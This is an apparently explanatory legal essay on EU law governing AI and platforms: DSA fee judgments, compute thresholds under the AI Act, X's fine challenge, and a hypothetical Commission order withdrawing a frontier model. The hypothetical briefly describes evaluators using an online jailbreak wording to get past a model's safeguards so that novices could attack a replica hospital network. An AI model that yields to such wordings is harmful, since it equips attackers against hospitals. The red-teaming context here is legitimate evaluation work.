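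In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (10 September 2025), the General Court rejected TikTok's argument that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures. The court found that the Commission had good reason to doubt that those figures were comparable, and that a common method treated the companies equally.

But the General Court ruled that the Commission should have set out the method for counting users in the delegated act, at least in reasonable detail. It called the method "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee, because nobody can work out a proportionate fee without first counting users. By attaching the method to individual decisions instead, the Commission had avoided consulting the member states' experts and giving Parliament and the Council a chance to object.

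The General Court used "essential" in a weaker sense than Article 290 TFEU, which bars the legislature from delegating the essential elements of a law. The Court meant a part of the calculation that the Commission may decide, but only in a delegated act.

The Commission offered several defences:

- The attachment only explained how it had reached its figure. The General Court looked at the wording, content and length of the document and found that it was a general method meant for every platform.
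- A detailed method would need updating every year, so putting it in a delegated act would be "counter-productive". The Commission did not show why, and the DSA's preamble itself gives changing technology as a reason for using delegated acts.
- Publishing the method would expose business secrets. The attached method contained none.

The General Court annulled the decisions on TikTok's and Meta's fees on the same ground, according to eucrim's *Case T-055/24*. It did not make the Commission return the money immediately, because the companies still owed a fee and the Commission needed the funds to supervise them. The decisions stay in effect until the Commission corrects the defect, but for no more than 12 months after the judgments become final. The European Audiovisual Observatory expects the Commission to adopt a new delegated act or amend the 2023 one.

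### If the Commission counted computing power the same way

The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but somebody has to decide which operations count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^24 to generate training data with an older model, then discards three quarters of that data. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 if everything counts, which triggers the presumption, but only 0.9 × 10^25 if the discarded data is excluded. The Act's preamble treats generating such data as part of training but doesn't address data that is discarded.

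The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models already advise companies on how to estimate computing power. Guidelines do not bind companies, and neither Parliament nor the Council can block them. If a guideline required companies to count the discarded material, the company in the example would have a reasonable case under the fee judgments.

Its best argument is that changing the count has the same effect as changing the threshold. Including the discarded material adds a third to this company's total, which for it is equivalent to lowering the threshold by a quarter. The Act requires a delegated act to change the threshold, so the Commission should not be able to get the same result with a guideline. The count also has greater consequences here than in TikTok's case, because it decides whether the company has the heaviest duties at all. A general document that applies to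 every developer closely resembles the method that the Commission attached to the fee decisions. The argument that techniques change too quickly has already failed once. The Act also provides a suitable tool, since Article 53(5) lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how to measure and calculate computing power for the records that companies must keep.

The Commission could reply that the fee judgments depended on the wording of one article. The DSA says the Commission "shall" lay down the fee method in a delegated act, but only that it "may" adopt one on how to count users when deciding which platforms are very large. The General Court rejected Zalando's argument that the classification rules breached legal certainty, though Courthouse News reported that Zalando criticised the lack of a clear way to count users after losing its case. The AI Act does not expressly require a delegated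 act on counting for classification, and Article 53(5) is also optional and concerns record-keeping. On this view, the guideline merely interprets the word "training", as any enforcer has to, and the courts can correct it. The fee decisions, by contrast, used the method to fix a sum that each company had to pay.

The Commission's reply is probably strong enough to protect a guideline that companies are free to depart from. It would be much weaker if the Commission refused to consider any other way of counting and designated the company based solely on the guideline. The guideline would then be a rule in practice, and the General Court judged the fee method by its effect rather than by what the Commission called it.

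The company would have trouble getting the question before a judge, because the case about the EBA's guidelines showed that it could not sue to annul a non-binding guideline. It would have to rely on its own count, decline to notify the Commission and wait for a designation or a fine that it could challenge. Even winning might not achieve much, because the Commission could then adopt the same counting rule as a delegated act or designate the model under the criteria for models below the threshold.

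### X and the Commission's combined roles

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA. The breaches included a paid "blue checkmark" that misled users and an unreliable archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Elon Musk, X.AI Holdings and two other X companies challenged the fine in three separate actions, which the General Court registered on 16 February 2026 (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026, *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*).

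The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists eight pleas by X.AI Holdings, none of which attacks the Commission's combination of roles itself. The closest concerns the right to a fair trial. X.AI Holdings says that the Commission never lawfully notified it of the objections, relied on undisclosed evidence and refused full access to the file. A campaign group that supports X nevertheless says the case challenges the Commission's "combined role as regulator, prosecutor, and judge" (ADF International's *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026)), and the other two actions may do so. Such a challenge would matter for AI, because the Commission also writes guidelines, investigates and imposes fines under the AI Act.

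The broader attack would face an established line of cases in competition law, where the Commission has combined these roles for decades. In *Schindler* (2013), a lift makers' cartel case, the Court of Justice accepted the arrangement because a company can challenge its fine before judges who may review every aspect of it. The DSA gives the courts the same full power over fines.

Three other pleas could affect the Commission's discretion more. In them, X.AI Holdings claims that the Commission read the DSA's rules on misleading design, advertising archives and researchers' access to data too broadly, and so imposed duties that the legislature never adopted. AI companies could make the same complaint if the Commission enforced the more detailed requirements in its guidelines or the code of practice as though they were in the AI Act.

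The AI Act also gives the EU courts full control over fines, but not over orders to withdraw a model. An AI company ordered to withdraw a model could therefore make a stronger complaint about the Commission's combined roles than one that had only been fined. The Commission would answer that a withdrawal protects the public rather than punishing anyone, so the safeguards for penalties do not apply.

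## A worked example: ordering a frontier model off the market

The Commission has not yet ordered any AI model off the EU market, so the case below and all its figures are invented, but the rules and judgments are real.

Ostrel, an American company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, releases a model in March 2026. The release date matters because full enforcement against models on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The model's training passed the computing threshold, and Ostrel accepts that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

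In the autumn, the AI Office evaluates the model with outside experts. They ask 20 people who have never hacked anything to take control of a replica hospital network, with ten attempts each. The novices succeed in 24 of 200 attempts (12%) with Ostrel's model. A similar group succeeds in 2 of 200 (1%) with the best model from two years earlier. Ostrel's safeguards normally block such requests, but the testers get around them with a trick wording circulating online.

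Ostrel disputes the finding because the replica had no alarms and no security staff. When the company repeats the test with both, novices succeed in 3 of 200 attempts (1.5%). It has since blocked the trick wording, and it points out that hundreds of European hospitals use the model to find their own weak points. Meanwhile, a leaked copy of the model's weights (its trained parameters) is spreading on file-sharing sites. The AI Office's experts estimate that the model will lead to 2 to 60 extra successful attacks on European hospitals a year. The Commission considers ordering Ostrel to withdraw the model.

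### What Article 93 lets the Commission demand

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure, all subject to the condition that they are "necessary and appropriate".

| Measure | Further condition | In Ostrel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 (documentation, copyright, an EU representative) | None | No use, because Ostrel's paperwork is in order |
| Reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Stronger safeguards against hacking requests |
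| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None | Sales to approved customers only, or no sales at all |

The article lets the Commission "request" these measures, which sounds milder than it is. A company that does not comply risks a fine, so a withdrawal request changes its legal position and it can sue. (Lawyers and journalists generally call it an order.)

On a literal reading, the Commission needs stronger grounds to demand a better filter than to take the whole model off the market. This is perhaps because the power to withdraw also covers models without systemic risk, for example when a company refuses to document its model, and a condition about systemic risk would make no sense there. But when the reason for withdrawal is danger, a judge would probably expect at least a serious and substantiated concern, since withdrawal costs the company more. A rise from 1% to 12% looks serious,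 but Ostrel's objections concern whether the danger is substantiated.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with Ostrel before requesting anything. Suppose the company offers to let only hospitals and security firms it has checked use the model's hacking abilities, and to report monthly on attempts to get around this limit. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

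A settlement would spare both sides a lawsuit, but it would leave open whether the model was as dangerous as the testers thought. It also might not be final. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, lets the European Commission reopen closed proceedings if the company breaks its commitments, if its information was misleading or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

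### Hearing the company, before or after

Article 94 gives AI companies the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's general law on product checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). The Commission would have to give Ostrel at least 10 working days to respond before making its order. In the order, it would have to state its exact grounds and tell Ostrel how and by when to challenge the decision. According to the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, these rights are a safeguard where the AI Act's own procedural rights are not enough.

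In an emergency the Commission may act before hearing the company, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. Acting first would be easier to justify here if criminals had started attacking hospitals with the model that week, because ten working days would be a long time to wait. If the test results had sat in the AI Office for two months, the Commission would struggle to explain why it couldn't wait two more weeks.

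The procedural rules seem to offer a faster route. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including blocking a model from the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that on first examination the company appears to have broken the law.

This power has a doubtful legal basis. The Commission adopted the procedural rules under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which let it set the arrangements for evaluating models and for proceedings that may end in a fine. None of the Act's articles on evaluations, measures and fines mentions interim orders, but the legislature gave the Commission the power to order them in the Digital Services Act. The procedural rules are an implementing act, which may fill in the details of a law but not add to it, and blocking a product is more than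 a detail. The Commission could cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case in which the Court of Justice let it order interim measures although the regulation did not mention them. It could also argue that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

Those arguments are respectable, but the Commission doesn't need to risk relying on them. Article 93, combined with the urgency exception in Article 18, would let it act about as quickly on firmer legal ground, without having to show that Ostrel broke any rule.

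### The fine

Suppose the Commission orders the withdrawal and Ostrel keeps selling the model. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Ostrel, 3% of €20 billion is €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum of €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, because 3% is only €3 million. The 3% limit is the higher one only for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

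The Commission can fine Ostrel only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Continuing to sell after a withdrawal order is plainly intentional. Releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous is not an offence in itself, so to fine Ostrel for the release, the Commission would have to show that the company had neglected a duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The Commission must first send Ostrel its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may be up to 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. Ostrel also gets access to the Commission's file. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by Ostrel may normally read other companies' confidential documents under strict conditions, but nobody on Ostrel's side may see the Commission's or the scientific panel's internal documents, which could include early doubts about the test.

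If the model earned Ostrel €100 million a month in the EU, the maximum fine would equal six months of sales, and Ostrel might decide to keep selling. The opening sentence of Article 101 authorises only fines. The article mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, only in the passage on setting the amount. The Commission could probably fine Ostrel again if it kept refusing, but it would have to repeat the procedure.

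### How far the judges would look

The EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. They have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they could cancel, reduce or increase Ostrel's. *Understanding Limits of Judicial Review in CL* (2014), which discusses competition cases, notes that this power covers only the penalty. The court could therefore annul the withdrawal order but not soften it. If it annulled the order, a fine for disobeying it would lose its basis too.

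EU judges also hold back when a decision rests on a complex assessment. One example is a dispute between the European Central Bank (ECB) and the French bank Crédit lyonnais over how much capital the bank needed. The ECB had refused to leave 34% of certain deposits out of the calculation, because the bank might have to sell assets quickly if savers withdrew their money. The General Court disagreed about that risk and annulled the decision. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-389/21 P* (2023) held that the General Court had wrongly substituted its own assessment for the ECB's. A&O Shearman's *ECB wins appeal on leverage ratio decision* explains that the General Court should have checked only for incorrect facts, a manifest error of assessment or a misuse of powers. A manifest error is a plain mistake, not just a judgment the judges would have made differently.

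Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, in his opinion in the same case, reserved the term "complex" for questions on which "reasonable and well-informed persons could, at least to some extent, disagree". A reader quotes the passage under Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), a commentary on a mobile phone merger. On that view, whether the novices succeeded 24 times is a question of fact that a judge can check fully, however long it takes to read the logs, but what 24 successes on a replica mean for a hospital in Lyon is a complex question.

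The merger judgment also confirmed that the Commission has no discretion in deciding what legal terms mean. The judges would therefore decide for themselves what "systemic risk" covers, and would leave the Commission some room only in deciding whether Ostrel's model fits the term.

### The evidence, tested against *Tetra Laval*

The EU courts check the Commission's predictions even when they defer to its judgment. In 2001 the Commission stopped Tetra Laval, the leading maker of carton packaging systems, from buying Sidel, a leading maker of plastic-bottle machines. It predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to win customers for the bottle machines. The Court of First Instance rejected the prediction, and in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005) the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal.

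Quack, Ehlermann and colleagues (2005), in *Antitrust and Competition Law Update*, quote the test that the judges apply. They had represented Tetra Laval, which may explain their enthusiasm, but the test has lasted. Applied to the order against Ostrel, it gives mixed results:

- **Is the evidence accurate?** Yes. Both sides accept the counts.
- **Is it reliable?** Luck does not explain the result. With 200 attempts, a rate of 12% is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way, so it stays far above 1%. The weak point is the replica. A network without alarms tells the Commission about badly defended hospitals, and it needs figures on how many of those there are.
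- **Is it consistent?** The two tests gave 12% and 1.5%, but on different networks. Both can be right. The Commission has to explain the gap and cannot simply prefer its own test.
- **Does it contain all the relevant information?** The EU courts judge a decision on the facts at the time the Commission took it. If Ostrel had blocked the trick wording by then, the Commission would be relying on a model that no longer existed in that form. It should test again, and if the testers quickly find another wording, its case becomes much stronger.
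- **Can it support the conclusion?** It easily supports the finding that the model helps novices more than older ones did. The estimate of 2 to 60 extra attacks a year needs more, because it also depends on how many novices want to attack a hospital.

That estimate is a prediction, and the Court said in *Tetra Laval* that the Commission must make predictions with great care. The quality of the evidence matters particularly where the chain of cause and effect is "dimly discernible". Ostrel would quote this often, but the 2023 merger judgment in *CK Telecoms* limits how much it helps Ostrel. Clifford Chance's *The EU Court of Justice's CK Telecoms judgment* (2023) explains that neither the complexity of a theory nor its being about the future raises the standard of proof, which Chillin'Competition reads as "more likely than not".

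A merger rule does not fit safety decisions well, though. A fatal hospital outage with a 10% chance of happening each year is unlikely, but few people would call that danger acceptable. The Commission should therefore have to show that the risk is more likely than not to exist at roughly the size it describes, not that the harm will probably happen. No EU court has yet said this about AI, but it would fit *Pfizer*, which allowed precautions against a risk that was uncertain but more than hypothetical. A range of 2 to 60 would then not defeat the order by itself, provided that even the low figure justified the order or the Commission explained why it gave weight to the high one.

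### Careful examination and reasons

The judges also check how the Commission reached its decision. *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), a European Court of Justice case, concerned a Japanese electron microscope that a Munich university had imported. Scientific instruments were free of customs duty unless a European firm made an equivalent. The Commission found a Philips microscope equivalent, so the university faced a bill for 31,110 marks.

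The Court accepted that the Commission needs room to judge technical questions. It held that this makes the rights of the person concerned even more important, because they allow a court to check whether the Commission had a proper basis for its judgment. The Commission had failed in three ways. Its experts had not shown that they knew chemistry, biology and the earth sciences, the fields in which the university would use the microscope. The university had no chance to put its case to them, and the Commission had copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

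The Commission also admitted that it always followed those experts, because it had no other source of information. It might be in a similar position with Ostrel's model. People who know how to get a model past its safeguards do not necessarily know how a hospital runs its network at night, so the order is open to challenge on that question. The Commission can easily fix this by adding someone with that knowledge to the group or letting the group consult one.

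Ostrel should also see and comment on the test design as well as the result before the decision. The procedural rules let it object to the experts. The Commission must examine the experts' contracts with any AI company over at least the previous 12 months, which also helps it avoid the conflicts of interest that have led to decisions on medicines being overturned.

The agency's written reasons must address the company's best points. If the agency said only that Ostrel's own test "does not alter the assessment", its decision would risk annulment. If it spent a page explaining why many hospitals resemble the replica more than Ostrel's version of it, the decision would probably survive, even if the judges found Ostrel's version more realistic.

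### Proportionality and the leaked copy

Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary and not cause harm out of proportion to the benefit. The leaked copy raises doubts about suitability, because Ostrel can switch off its own service but cannot get back files from strangers' computers. The AI Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall cover AI systems and do not mention models, so they don't settle how much a company must do about copies.

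The Commission's best answer is that running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, so the novices in the test would mostly use Ostrel's service, and withdrawing the model would still stop them. This fails once somebody offers the leaked copy cheaply online. Such a service might well be "making available" the model, because the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes commercial supply free of charge. But Article 93 applies to providers, which the Act defines as those who develop a model or have it developed, and a firm that hosts a stolen model has done neither.

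Necessity is the order's weakest point, because Ostrel has offered to let only approved customers use the hacking abilities. In *Tetra Laval* the Court held that the Commission could not reject promises about future conduct on principle and had to consider whether they would work. The Commission would therefore have to show that Ostrel's checks would fail, for instance because its own testers could pass them with a false company name. Without such evidence, the judges would ask why the Commission had not chosen a restriction, which would protect most hospitals and let them keep using the model for their own defence. An order limiting the model to approved customers is much easier to defend than a full withdrawal.

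If the checks don't work, the last part of the test requires the Commission to weigh the attacks the order would prevent against the loss to customers, including the hospitals. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission decides how much risk is acceptable, so a judge would intervene only if the balance were plainly unreasonable.

### While the court decides

Suing does not suspend the order, but under Articles 278 and 279 TFEU, Ostrel can ask the President of the General Court to suspend it until judgment. Ostrel must show that its case has some merit and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The President then weighs the interests on both sides. Lost sales rarely count as irreparable, because money can make up for them. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would probably fail this test, while a start-up with only one model might argue that it would not survive until the judgment.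 Even then, patients' safety would weigh heavily against suspension. Pfizer asked for a suspension of the ban on its antibiotic in 1999 and was refused.

Tetra Laval won its case a year after the Commission's prohibition, which is quick for these courts. Ostrel would probably have replaced the model within that time. It could still claim damages, but only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law, so for most purposes the Commission's decision on that model would be final. The hearing before the decision is therefore more valuable to the company than a later judgment.

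### Why it matters that a court can check

Judicial review protects Ostrel, and it is also relevant to whether the legislature could grant the power at all. *Meroni* requires that even the Commission's powers be clearly defined, and a court can hardly keep a vague power within limits. Yet Article 93 sets almost no criteria for withdrawing a model. Unlike ESMA's power over short selling, the power has no list of factors to weigh and no time limit. A judge reviewing an order would have to rely mostly on standards from outside Article 93, such as the case law on evidence and proportionality.

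Ostrel could therefore argue, under Article 277 TFEU, that Article 93 is itself invalid. To save the order, the Commission's lawyers would want the judges to leave the Commission a wide margin of discretion. But the wider that margin, the harder it would be to show that judges can keep the Commission within limits, which the lawyers would have to do to save Article 93.

They could reduce the difficulty by keeping the parts of the decision separate. Judges can find the Commission wrong about the logs, the realism of the replica or the checks on customers, but they have no objective measure of whether 12% is too much. If the Commission states its limit openly and gives its reasons, a judge can at least check whether it treated another company's model the same way, and a member of Parliament can attack the limit itself. If the limit appears only in a technical annex, an unelected expert may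 in effect have set it.

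## National authorities and the 2026 amendment of the AI Act

Only the Commission could order Ostrel to withdraw its model. But if a Polish software firm used that model to build a tool for screening job applicants, a Polish authority would normally supervise the tool. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, a finished product that may contain one or more models. National authorities supervise most systems, although in July 2026 the legislature transferred supervision of some of the most widely used ones to the Commission.

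### What a national authority may decide

The heaviest duties on AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and systems used for things like hiring, credit scoring and border control. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can ban it from the national market if the company does not act. Other member states and the Commission normally have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified.

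Article 82 leaves the authorities more discretion. It covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must make the company remove the risk, and the Commission then reviews the measure.

National authorities can only ask the Commission and its AI Office for help with general-purpose models. Suppose the Polish authority finds that the screening tool rejects women more often because of the model inside it. It can order the tool off the Polish market, but it cannot rule that the model itself breaks the Act. Article 88 lets it ask the Commission to use its powers over the model where the authority's work requires this. If it cannot get enough information about the model from the company, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to pass on whatever the Office considers relevant.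 *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a study of Poland's plans by the think tank interface, found no clear guidance on how national and EU authorities would handle a joint investigation.

### Two judgments against Germany

These authorities can bar a product from a market, so it matters whether a minister can tell them what to decide. The Court of Justice has addressed this question in two cases against Germany.

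The 2010 case (C-518/07) concerned data protection. An EU directive required the authorities that check how companies use personal data to act with "complete independence", but the governments of the German states could oversee them. Germany argued that the authorities had to be independent only of the companies they inspected. It said democracy required an unbroken chain in which voters elect a parliament, parliament controls the government and the government directs its officials. The Advocate General advised the Court to dismiss the case.

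The Court ruled against Germany. A state government may have its own interest in the data, for instance to collect taxes. The mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the directive, because officials might make the decisions they expected their superiors to want. The Court held that democracy does not rule out authorities outside the normal hierarchy, as long as they obey the law and answer to the courts. Parliament can still define their powers, have a say in appointing their heads and require them to report.

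*Commission v Germany* (C-718/18), decided on 2 September 2021, was harder because energy regulators do more than check whether companies follow rules. They also have to control what the owners of power lines and gas pipes charge, because these firms usually have local monopolies. EU directives from 2009 gave national regulators the exclusive power to fix or approve the charges, or the methods for calculating them, and barred the regulators from taking government instructions. In Germany, however, the federal government set the methods by ordinance, and the regulator applied them.

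Germany argued that the directives' criteria were too general to guide a regulator. Without government rules, it said, the regulator would have wide discretion over an important part of the economy and too little democratic legitimacy to exercise it, so somebody answerable to parliament had to make those choices.

The Court answered that the EU rules were detailed enough. The directives, together with EU regulations on cross-border trade in gas and electricity, require charges to be objective, non-discriminatory and in line with actual costs. Citing *Meroni* and the 2014 short-selling judgment, it held that the regulators' powers are for implementing the law, rest on specialised technical assessment and do not involve political choices. It also repeated its 2010 answer on democracy. Germany changed its energy law in 2023 to give the regulator the powers it had lacked.

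The Court took a broad view of what counts as technical. The method for calculating network charges affects how much households pay and how much investors earn, and a regulator can favour either group while meeting all the directives' criteria. The judgment therefore helps anyone defending an expert body's discretion, but it allows regulators to be independent of politicians only if the legislature has already made the political choices.

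### Whether the AI Act is detailed enough

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This requirement is weaker than the one in the energy directives, which expressly prohibited regulators from taking instructions, and the "complete independence" required of data protection authorities. The EU's general law on product checks uses the same wording for the people who inspect toys and machines, and governments often give that work to bodies under a minister. A government could plausibly argue that Article 70 stops a minister from interfering in an individual case but not from setting general priorities.

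The Act requires more independent supervision for some sensitive uses. Under Article 74(8), data protection authorities, or bodies with the same guarantees of independence, must supervise high-risk systems in areas such as policing, migration and the courts. The 2010 standard therefore applies to the supervisors of those systems, whatever Article 70 means for the rest.

Many of the Act's other rules are at least as precise as the energy criteria. An inspector can check whether a high-risk system keeps logs, whether its documentation is complete and whether a person can stop it. Others are looser, such as Article 9, which requires the risk that remains after all safeguards to be "acceptable" but does not define the word. Technical standards are supposed to make such rules more concrete, but the European Commission acknowledges that they are late in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal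 that led to the 2026 amendment. Until the standards arrive, an authority that disagrees with a company about acceptable risk must rely mostly on its own judgement.

The Court would probably still give the same answer for most of the Act, since it accepted fairly general criteria for energy charges. Article 82 would be the hardest case. A system covered by that article already complies with every rule the legislature wrote, so the authority cannot claim to be merely applying those rules. The Commission's review makes the article easier to defend, because the Commission makes the final decision and is answerable to the European Parliament.

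### Poland's compromise

Most countries that have chosen their authorities split the work among existing regulators. France, for example, plans to use 14. According to interface, Poland is the only country creating an entirely new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, as its sole market surveillance authority.

In September 2025, Poland's digital affairs ministry proposed an independent body with its own office of 100 staff, which would have cost 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years. The ministry argued that the body needed its own office to be independent, and that having several regulators compete for Poland's few AI specialists would cost more. The finance ministry replied that the AI Act does not require a new publicly funded office. It suggested using a unit inside the digital affairs ministry instead, and later suggested placing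 the office within the telecoms regulator.

The Polish bill adopts a cheaper version, at about 278 million złoty, a saving of 38%. The new authority keeps its decision-making powers, but the digital affairs ministry provides its staff and technical support. The bill guarantees the independence of the authority's members, and of the officials working for them, when they supervise companies. An earlier draft also gave the authority's chair sole control over hiring and managing those officials. The late February 2026 draft leaves that control with the ministry's director general, who only has to cooperate with the chair. The bill had not yet reached parliament at that point and could still change.

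The ministry's officials would have to act independently of the people who decide on their promotion. Austria lost a similar case in 2012 (C-614/10). The members of its data protection authority were free from instructions, but a federal civil servant managed its daily work and its staff came from the Federal Chancellery. The Court found that this fell short of complete independence, partly because an official may want a good evaluation from a superior.

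That ruling does not settle how to read the milder wording of Article 70, so the Polish model may well be lawful for hiring tools and credit scoring. But if the new body is the only market surveillance authority, it needs the guarantees of a data protection authority when it oversees police systems. EU law requires such an authority to choose its own staff and have sole direction over them. The February draft is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

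### The systems that moved to Brussels

The AI Act already let the AI Office supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, makes this competence exclusive and extends it to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The new Article 75 contains exceptions for fields with their own specialised supervisors.

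| AI system | Who supervises its maker |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that trained its model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a Polish firm builds on another company's model | National authority |
| A hiring tool built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A medical device containing a model maker's own system | National authority |
| A model maker's own system for running a power grid | National authority |
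| A bank's credit-scoring system, built on the bank's own general-purpose model | National authority |
| A model maker's own system for helping judges | National authority |

National authorities also remain responsible for supervising most organisations that only use these systems. If an employer buys a hiring tool from a model maker, its national authority supervises the employer and the AI Office supervises the model maker.

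The Commission's main reason for the change was expertise. In its *Digital Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to the member states, it pointed out that companies build more and more systems on general-purpose models, which the AI Office already knows how to test. It estimated that it would need 53 full-time staff for the new work, while the member states together would need 117.

Member states asked whether the AI Office would be independent enough and whether it should become an agency. In the *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the European Commission answered that the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one, and so does not have to meet the same independence requirements. This is correct on the wording of the Act, but it means that the legislature moved supervision of some AI systems from bodies that must be independent to a department that need not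 be. A better argument for the Commission is that the Treaties forbid its members to take instructions from any government, so a national minister cannot direct the AI Office, although a commissioner can.

### Stronger powers over the chatbot than over the model

The AI Office has powers over the systems it now supervises that it does not have over models. Article 75a lets its officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. Article 75b also lets the Office make a company's commitments binding, as it can with models.

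Article 75c covers decisions that a company has broken the rules, and the fines that may follow. It also allows periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. For Ostrel, at €20 billion a year, that would be up to about €2.7 million a day. The Commission could therefore put steady pressure on Ostrel over its chatbot, but it has no equally clear power to do so over the model that runs it. It also cannot easily use its power over the chatbot to regulate the model, because the rules for AI systems cover matters such as prohibited practices, labelling and high-risk uses, not systemic risk.

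Throughout these articles, the final text names "the AI Office" as the body that decides. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (February 2026) still had the Court reviewing "decisions of the Commission" on fines, but the final version changes these to decisions of the AI Office. Taken literally, the final wording would have a department without legal personality fining companies in its own name.

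The wording causes no legal problem in itself, because under Article 3(47) "AI Office" still means the Commission. But the drafting is untidy, and an official who read it literally and signed a fine without the College's authorisation would give the company an easy ground for annulment.

### Who writes the enforcement powers

The European Commission had wanted to settle most of this later. Its November 2025 proposal would have given the AI Office, in general terms, all the powers of a market surveillance authority. An implementing act would then "define the enforcement powers" and the procedures for using them, including the Office's ability to impose fines. According to the proposal's preamble, the act would determine which of the powers in the EU's law on product checks the Office should have.

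Leaving these powers to an implementing act would have been hard to defend in court. Deciding whether officials may search a company's offices goes well beyond setting uniform conditions for carrying out a law, and after the 2012 sea-border judgment the legislature would probably have had to grant such an intrusive power itself. The Commission could have replied that its proposal already outlined the powers and that fines had to stay within the Act's ceilings, so the implementing act would only have narrowed what the legislature had granted. The proposal also described the whole package as "technical in nature" and contained no impact assessment.

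The Council did not accept this approach. Its February text wrote the powers into the law, but still told the Commission to "further define" them in an implementing act. By the final text, the implementing act had shrunk to practical matters, namely access to the file, the terms for disclosing documents and the details of limitation periods. (Member states' ambassadors confirmed the agreement with Parliament on 13 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026).)

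According to the preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, it was necessary to frame "certain essential elements" of the powers. The phrase comes from Article 290 TFEU and the case law on delegation, which suggests that the drafters had the limits on delegation in mind. The preamble also states that the AI Office may not rely on a more general power to avoid the conditions the law sets for a specific one.

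### From a duty to an option

According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, the Council's first compromise would have obliged the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The second compromise replaced "shall" with "may", and the final Article 75a keeps "may".

Reasonable suspicion is a low threshold. If the AI Office had a strict duty to act whenever that threshold was met, a competitor or campaign group could have argued that it was breaking the law each time it did not pursue a plausible complaint, and the Office would have had to spread its staff over many small cases. The Commission has a similar freedom to set priorities in competition law. However, this freedom also allows the AI Office not to pursue a large company without having to tell the public why.

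If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, Article 75 lets it send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it will use its powers or why it will not. When a national authority asks the Commission to act against a general-purpose model under Article 88, the Commission has no such deadline and does not have to explain a refusal, though the possible harm may be much greater.

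### A start date that the Commission would have chosen

The most unusual delegation in the proposal would let the Commission trigger the start of the rules for high-risk systems. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards that companies needed were not ready. Under the proposal, the Commission would decide when "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would then start six months later for uses such as hiring, and twelve months later for AI in regulated products. If the Commission made no decision, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

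Member states asked what kind of legal act the decision would be. The European Commission replied that it would only confirm that the support was available. It would not amend or supplement the law, as a delegated act under Article 290 does, or set uniform conditions for carrying it out, as an implementing act under Article 291 does. Two weeks earlier, the Commission had explained that it left the conditions for the decision unspecified on purpose, to allow some flexibility, for example if some standards were finished before others.

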